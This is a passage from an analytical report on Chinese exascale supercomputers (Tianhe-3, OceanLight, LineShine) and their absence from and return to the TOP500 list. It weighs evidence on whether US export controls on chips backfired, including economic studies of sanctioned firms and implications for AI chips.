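Some Western accounts treat Tianhe Xingyi as the public name of Tianhe-3, an exascale computer in the same family. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tianhe-3 as a machine of more than 110,000 nodes with a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. Each node has one MT-3000 processor, with 16 general-purpose cores, 1,536 accelerator cores and a speed of up to 11.5 teraflop/s. At that speed, 110,000 nodes would reach about 1.3 exaflop/s, and reaching 1.6 exaflop/s would take about 139,000 nodes. The team ran its own program on at most 8,192 nodes, so the paper describes the full machine's size and peak speed but does not measure them. It does not give the machine's location.

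The case for Guangzhou comes mainly from Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*. Morgan writes that Tianhe-3 started at the Guangzhou center in October 2021 and reached its full size in December 2023, the month the center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi. He estimates Tianhe-3's peak at 2.05 exaflop/s and its Linpack speed at perhaps 1.57.

More of the evidence suggests that Tianhe-3 is in Tianjin, home of the earlier Tianhe-1A. In 2017 The Next Platform cited James Lin, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computing center, as saying that NUDT's exascale machine would go to Tianjin, not Guangzhou. Asia Times also places Tianhe-3 there. The most specific evidence is a 2023 Chinese procurement notice, quoted in The Next Platform's report on Tianhe Xingyi. The buyer wanted computing time on MT-3000 processors and sought no competing bids because, it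 said, only the Tianjin center could provide it.

The notice shows that an MT-3000 system was running in Tianjin before the Guangzhou unveiling. It does not rule out a second one in Guangzhou, and The Next Platform guessed that Tianhe Xingyi used the same processor. But Chen's estimate was five times Tianhe-2A's peak, and 1.6 exaflop/s is 16 times that peak, which is hard to reconcile with a single machine. Two separate machines seem more likely, but the published evidence does not settle the question, since a deliberately low estimate would also explain the gap.

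### Why the leading machines stayed off the list

Accounts differ on when the withdrawal began. insideHPC (2025) dates it to 2017, which is too early. Tianhe-2A's 61.4 petaflop/s exceeds the theoretical peak of the Xeon Phi machine, so NSCC-GZ or NUDT must have submitted that result after the accelerators changed. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021. That date fits better, because by then China had two exascale machines it could have entered, Tianhe-3 and Sunway OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight. In 2022 Dongarra said the TOP500 had received no benchmark runs from either, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*.

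China's most powerful systems were missing from the list, but older and smaller ones remained. The November 2026 edition still includes 18 Chinese machines, compared with 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The usual explanation for China's absence is fear of further US restrictions. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quotes an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work, who said submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. Dongarra has offered the same reason several times. In 2023 he speculated to the South China Morning Post's Ling that a first-place ranking might lead Washington to restrict more technology. He has also said Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results.

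This explanation is plausible, but few independent sources support it. Much of the press coverage, including a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that Asia Financial summarized, goes back to Dongarra, who was partly speculating. The fear had a basis in US practice, since the listings of 2015 and 2019 had targeted the builders of China's fastest computers. But withholding results gave only limited protection, because the 2022 rule applies whether or not anyone has run Linpack on a machine.

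insideHPC noted that the exascale machines were also missing from a Chinese computing society's ranking of the country's 100 fastest computers. A wish to keep the machines' speed out of public view would explain that omission, but a boycott of a foreign list would not.

### How research papers revealed the machines

Scientists who used the machines still wanted to publish. Many competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding work in supercomputing, and a convincing entry has to describe the computer as well as the program. Outsiders learned from such entries in 2021 that two Chinese machines had passed one exaflop/s.

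*Unfolding an Atomistic World* gives OceanLight, which it calls New Sunway, 107,520 nodes and a peak of 1.5 exaflop/s. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 102,400 nodes with 13.824 teraflop/s each, or 1.42 exaflop/s in total. The node counts differ by 5%, but the speeds per node are consistent, since 107,520 nodes at 13.824 teraflop/s each would reach 1.49 exaflop/s.

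Eight months before China unveiled LineShine, the 2025 flame paper also described a 256-node "LS pilot system" with the same processor, the LX2. In April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* described LineShine itself, with 20,480 nodes. It also reported tests on another exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, with 5,632 nodes and eight accelerators in each.

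Papers are a poor substitute for a ranking because they usually give a machine's theoretical peak and the speed of the program they describe rather than a Linpack result. Fortune (2026) counted five publicly verified exascale computers in June 2026, of which only LineShine was Chinese.

### LineShine

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, about 100 kilometers from Guangzhou. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack and took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809. It kept first place in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that "no other big system from China was reported."

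The machine is directly linked to NSCC-GZ through its chief designer, Lu Yutong, who directs both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centers, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Work on the hardware began in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

Unlike Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-2A, LineShine has no separate accelerators. Its LX2 processor has 304 cores that use the Arm instruction set, and each core has its own unit for multiplying matrices. The flame paper describes an operation on blocks of 8 × 8 numbers. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, and 128 operations per cycle is exactly what the published speed requires:

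304 × 128 × 1.55 GHz = 60.3 teraflop/s.

One LX2 therefore has about 25 times the peak performance of a Matrix-2000. It also has High Bandwidth Memory, which the Matrix-2000 lacked. Its 32 gigabytes of this memory supply data at about 4 terabytes per second.

*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the human brain, counts 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each, for a peak of 2.735 exaflop/s. At 608 cores per node, that is 13,789,440 cores, matching the TOP500 entry. The April paper's lower count of 20,480 nodes, which some press reports repeat, probably describes an earlier stage of construction or part of the machine.

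LineShine achieved 80% of its peak speed on Linpack, compared with 62% for Tianhe-2. It also came first on HPCG, a benchmark that depends on moving data, with 22 petaflop/s, only 1% of its Linpack speed. Dongarra reports that the brain simulation ran at 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak.

The machine has two weaknesses. It draws 42 megawatts, about 42% more than El Capitan, but is only 22% faster on Linpack. It also ranked fourth on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI. Tom's Hardware reported that it reached 7.92 exaflop/s on that test, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7.

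### Who made LineShine's chips, and why China entered it

*Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the machine entirely domestic. That may be true of the chip's design and manufacture, but the Arm instruction set comes from a British company. Dongarra describes the LX2 as a custom Chinese processor and says its manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated."

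Huawei probably helped design the chip. Morgan states as fact that the Shenzhen center developed it with Huawei, and Tom's Hardware cites a market research firm that also credits the company. The April 2026 paper offers some support, since it describes running LineShine with KML, a mathematical library that Huawei wrote for its own Arm processors. The center has not named a partner. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactured the chip, because US controls rule out the leading foreign manufacturer, but nobody has published an examination of the chip.

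The explanations for China's return to the list come from outside observers. Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the machine's speed did not surprise him, but the decision to submit it did. Tom's Hardware offers two reasons for that decision: the project reportedly used no public money, which would make disclosure less politically risky, and the machine has no Western parts whose supply the US government could cut off.

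The lack of Western parts cannot be the whole explanation, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also ran on Chinese processors and stayed off the list. The Shenzhen center may also have had less to lose, since it had been on the Entity List since 2021 and under the wider controls on foreign-made chips since 2022. A chip factory that still needs foreign equipment would have more to lose, which may be why the center published LineShine's speed but, like NUDT in 2017, did not disclose the manufacturing process.

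## Did the controls backfire?

The controls delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade, but their wider effect is disputed. Critics say they strengthened China's chip industry at Intel's expense, defenders say they did what export controls can do, and others think China would have built its own processors anyway. The controls led to the use of the Matrix-2000 in Tianhe-2, but they almost certainly did not lead to Sunway TaihuLight, and nobody has shown that they led to LineShine.

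### The case that they backfired

In April 2015 The Register predicted "blowback", the CIA's word for an action's unintended harm. It expected a slight delay before Beijing funded processors to rival American ones. Lu Yutong presented the Matrix-2000 three months later, and The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* concluded that the ban had led to Chinese designs arriving "far sooner than most might have thought."

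Intel probably lost an immediate sale of about 36,000 Knights Landing chips, since the planned upgrade needed 5.1 teraflop/s of accelerators per node, or about two chips. It also stood to lose later orders. Lu told Scientific Computing World that the Chinese part was "just an accelerator" for now, but that NUDT's next system would replace the Intel central processors too.

Former NSA director Michael Hayden made a general case for looser limits. He wrote that the health of the American computer industry had come to matter more than a lead in computing power over any one country, because the NSA relied on that industry. He still favored limits for Cuba and North Korea. His argument supports the critics, but he was writing about an older policy, not Tianhe-2.

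Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) extends the argument to LineShine. It credits the sanctions with much of China's return to first place, because engineers who could no longer rely on foreign chips redesigned the whole architecture. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, likewise calls the machine a direct answer to US controls. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in showing that sanctions fail, and its evidence is mainly that the machine came after the sanctions.

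### The case that they worked

The US government's stated concern was that American processors were helping nuclear weapons work, and refusing to supply them could end American participation whatever China built next. By that standard the decision largely succeeded. Intel stopped both shipments and support, but Tianhe-2A still ran on more than 35,000 Xeons that Intel had delivered earlier.

The controls also delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade, probably by about two and a half years, and made NUDT pay for a new chip and the software to run it. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) thought that new Xeon Phis would have taken Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflop/s well before TaihuLight appeared. But the delay did not put an American machine back in first place, because TaihuLight was Chinese too.

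The defenders cited here speak about export controls in general, not about the 2015 listing. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in 2024 that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, accused China in 2026 of using LineShine to persuade the world that controls are useless. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa call the Entity List a valuable tool because listed firms shrink. All three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

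### The case that they changed little

China had been funding the development of its own processors since 2001. Hu, Zhang and Fu (2015), in *An introduction to CPU and DSP design in China*, trace the effort through three five-year plans. The 863 program supported the first generation, which included the Loongson and ShenWei processors and NUDT's YHFT line of digital signal processors. From 2006, a second national program worked to turn these designs into products, and from 2011 it worked to get government and industry to use them. Hu is affiliated with the company that makes Loongson chips, so he has an interest in a favorable account, but the dates are easy to check against the machines.

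Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, cites a 2010 People's Daily article that announced Tianhe-2 as a fully domestic computer. Tsay reports that NUDT's FT-1500 processors were expected to power all of it but ended up only in the front-end system, and took this as a sign that Chinese processors were not yet powerful enough. NUDT's reliance on Intel therefore looks like a stopgap, and officials had a reason to end it regardless of sanctions. The Register predicted blowback, but it also quoted an industry editor as saying that Chinese governments distrusted foreign-controlled chips for the same reason Washington distrusted Huawei equipment.

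### When work on the Matrix-2000 began

NUDT has not published the date it began developing the new chips. Lu said the engineers were adapting a signal processor they had already developed. The YHFT line was by then more than a decade old, and *Research and Development of High Performance YHFT Digital Signal Processor* describes a 2004 model with a peak of 1.4 gigaflop/s. The Next Platform reasoned in July 2015 that NUDT could not promise delivery within a year unless it had already developed and tested the new chips.

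That inference looks weaker now, because delivery took more than two years and the design changed in that time. The chip planned in 2015 was to run at about 1 GHz and draw about 200 watts, while the finished version ran at 1.2 GHz and drew up to 240 watts. At exactly 1 GHz, its 128 cores would have reached only 2.05 teraflop/s, short of the 2.4 that Lu announced, so either her clock speed was rounded or the core count had not been settled.

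The new chip was also far faster than what NUDT had shown in public. Hu and colleagues summarize a special issue on domestic processors that a Chinese journal published in April 2015. The issue described an NUDT signal processor with a single-precision peak of 64 gigaflop/s. The Matrix-2000 was to reach about 4,800 gigaflop/s, or 75 times as much.

WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* states that NUDT designed the chip exclusively to replace Tianhe-2's Intel accelerators. This and Lu's account can both be true if NUDT already had the underlying architecture and turned it into this chip after Intel withdrew in autumn 2014. NUDT would then have had about nine months before Lu's presentation and three years before it installed the chips.

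Whenever work on the Matrix-2000 began, NUDT was waiting for Knights Landing when the supply stopped, and would otherwise have been unlikely to put the Matrix-2000 into Tianhe-2. This is the critics' best evidence that the controls backfired. The chip may also have had a lasting influence. WikiChip abbreviates its name to MT-2000, which suggests a link to the MT-3000 in Tianhe-3. But in 2017 The Next Platform still knew of no decision to use the Matrix-2000 in any of China's three planned exascale designs.

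### Whether Sunway TaihuLight was a response

TaihuLight took first place 16 months after the listing, with 40,960 ShenWei processors of 260 cores each. The organization that designed TaihuLight had already built a smaller machine in 2011, Sunway BlueLight, from 16-core ShenWei chips.

The April 2015 special issue also described a prototype with four management cores and 256 computing cores, for a total of 260, the same as TaihuLight's processor. Its peak speed was more than 1 teraflop/s, and Hu and colleagues guessed that a world-leading computer would soon follow. The issue came out two months after the listing and about eight months after the government's notice to Intel. That is too little time to design such a processor, make a prototype and write a paper about it.

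The Wuxi center, which bought TaihuLight, had no need to avoid Intel, since the US did not add the center to the Entity List until 2021. Feldman concluded that the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already due to get ShenWei chips.

The embargo may still have influenced TaihuLight. Its finished processor reached about 3 teraflop/s, well above the figure given for the prototype, and the government could have released money faster after the embargo. Feldman wrote that the embargo led to a "more concerted effort" on domestic chips, but cited no budget or project as evidence. TaihuLight therefore mainly supports the view that the controls changed little.

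### Fast chips and useful ones

The critics' argument relies on TaihuLight's high Linpack score, but scientists need a machine that runs their own programs well. TaihuLight was nine times as fast as Japan's K computer on Linpack but had about the same amount of memory. Each of its processors could fetch 136.5 gigabytes per second from memory, or one 64-bit number for every 180 or so operations it could perform. Even the Matrix-2000 had more memory bandwidth for its speed, with one number for every 128 operations.

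Expert teams still got good results. Three programs that ran on TaihuLight were finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, and two of them sustained 30 to 40 petaflop/s, roughly a quarter to a third of the machine's peak. Dongarra concluded that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine." But specialists spend months tuning a single program for the prize, so these results are weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

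For Tianhe-2A, the embargo added work in software, where China was weakest. Tsay reported that less than 10% of Chinese supercomputing money went to software, while in the United States the software budget was about a third of the hardware budget. The Next Platform expected moving programs to the Matrix-2000 to be "possibly profoundly painful." Defenders of the controls can fairly point to this extra work, which the machine's peak speed does not show. Nobody has published how many of Tianhe-2's users moved their programs, or how long it took.

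### Who made the chips

Chinese institutions designed these processors, but the public record does not establish who manufactured them. NUDT said only that a factory in China had made the Matrix-2000, and LineShine's manufacturer is undisclosed. Feldman wrote that a Shanghai design center had manufactured TaihuLight's chip, but probably confused design with production, because Hu and colleagues name the same center as the developer of the ShenWei line. The manufacturing process is also unknown.

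Even a factory in China may depend on foreign equipment. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Technological Leadership?* that after the United States restricted exports of its own chip technology, Chinese firms bought more lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under American pressure. These purchases do not show that ASML's machines printed any of the supercomputer chips, but if foreign tools did make them, the 2015 controls moved China's dependence from Intel to the toolmakers.

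### What would show that sanctions caused the success

LineShine reached first place eleven years after the listing. The sequence in Xinhua's commentary, sanctions first and success later, would be the same whether the controls helped, hurt or had no effect. For example, if China would have built the same machine in 2024 without any controls, then the controls delayed it by two years.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need similar Chinese programs that the United States did not restrict. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in each group:

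effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before).

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as rising budgets. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the listing.

The Sunway program, which was not listed, is the closest thing to a comparison group. Its best Linpack result rose from 0.8 petaflop/s in 2011 to 93 in 2016, while the Tianhe line went from 33.9 in 2013 to 61.4 in about 2018. Sunway made far more progress, the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts. But this compares only two programs, and Sunway had committed to Chinese processors years earlier. Its managers could also see that their center might be listed next, so the sanctions may have influenced them too.

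### What happened to other restricted firms

Economists have made better comparisons for companies. Crosignani and colleagues followed Chinese companies for three years before and after the US government first put them on one of three export control lists, including the Entity List. They compared these companies with others that were not listed, or not yet. The listed companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This is clear evidence of substitution, although a count of suppliers does not show whether the new parts were as good.

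The same study supports Hayden's concern about American industry. The US suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% after adjusting for market movements, a combined loss of $130 billion, and their revenue fell 8.6%. The suppliers did not find replacement customers within three years.

Studies of innovation seem to conflict. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. It compared importers of the controlled goods with importers of goods that officials had dropped from the draft rule, two unusually similar groups. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted fields.

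Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the reverse for companies on the Entity List. They matched each one with an unlisted company that had a similar patent record. The listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjustment for quality, and the whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* helps explain the difference. It reports that listed companies raised research spending relative to their size by 16.58% the next year but produced no more innovation, and perhaps less.

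Separating suppliers from targets resolves part of the conflict. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, which fits the surge among suppliers after 2007. Cutting a company off from its American partners can hurt it while helping the Chinese firms that replace them.

Albertson and colleagues estimate that listing also cut companies' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, without pushing the average firm toward insolvency. They could not tell from their data whether firms moved business into new entities, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

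None of these estimates applies directly to NUDT, which was both the customer that lost access to Intel's chips and the supplier that replaced them. Cao and colleagues excluded research institutes and government agencies, and the innovation that Liu and colleagues measured came mostly from firms not owned by the state.

### How far the case applies to AI chips

LineShine's first place is weak evidence about AI. Reuters noted in June 2026 that the TOP500 does not measure AI capacity and that most big cloud companies do not enter it (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Goodrich, who defends the controls, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did. That is one person's estimate, but a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues had already found that xAI's Colossus was probably more powerful than El Capitan.

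Production volume is the largest difference, because a factory that has to discard most of its chips can still supply one prestigious supercomputer but not an industry. Tianhe-2A had a one-time need for about 35,600 accelerators. The US licenses for AI chip sales to China between December 2025 and May 2026 covered about 25 times as many.

Linpack also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. LineShine's LX2 processor performs about 241 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 241 × 16, or about 3,860. The ceiling for case-by-case review of chip sales to China is 21,000, more than five times as high. American firms may therefore get permission to sell chips there that are far more powerful for AI than China's best-known domestic supercomputer chip.

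AI chips also need large amounts of very fast memory. NUDT wanted such memory for the Matrix-2000 but went without it because, according to The Next Platform, it was difficult and expensive to make. LineShine has it, but only 32 gigabytes per processor. According to Reuters, the machine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because US controls still cover the tools for making them.

Chinese AI companies can use software to get more out of weaker American chips, an option NUDT lacked when it had to replace its American supplier. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that more efficient methods have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Their main example is Tencent, which ran a large model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rules then allowed.

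Critics expect the controls to backfire more strongly in AI. In 2025 remarks quoted by Liu and colleagues, René Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, warned that controls force other ecosystems to mature, and the analyst Dan Wang concluded that American restrictions had on balance accelerated Chinese innovation. Haas has a commercial interest in open markets, but the economic logic is sound. The Matrix-2000 had essentially one customer, while a Chinese company that makes a good AI chip can sell it to every firm that can't get enough from Nvidia.

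*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) adds that Chinese research accounted for 26% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2025, up from 1% in 2000, and had overtaken the American share in 2021. It concludes that restrictions on scientific knowledge are losing their effect. But chipmakers need more than knowledge. The 2015 listing barely affected chip factories, so NUDT could get its accelerator made once it had a design. Chinese AI chip designers have a much larger market than NUDT had, but they also need far more chips from factories whose equipment the United States now restricts.
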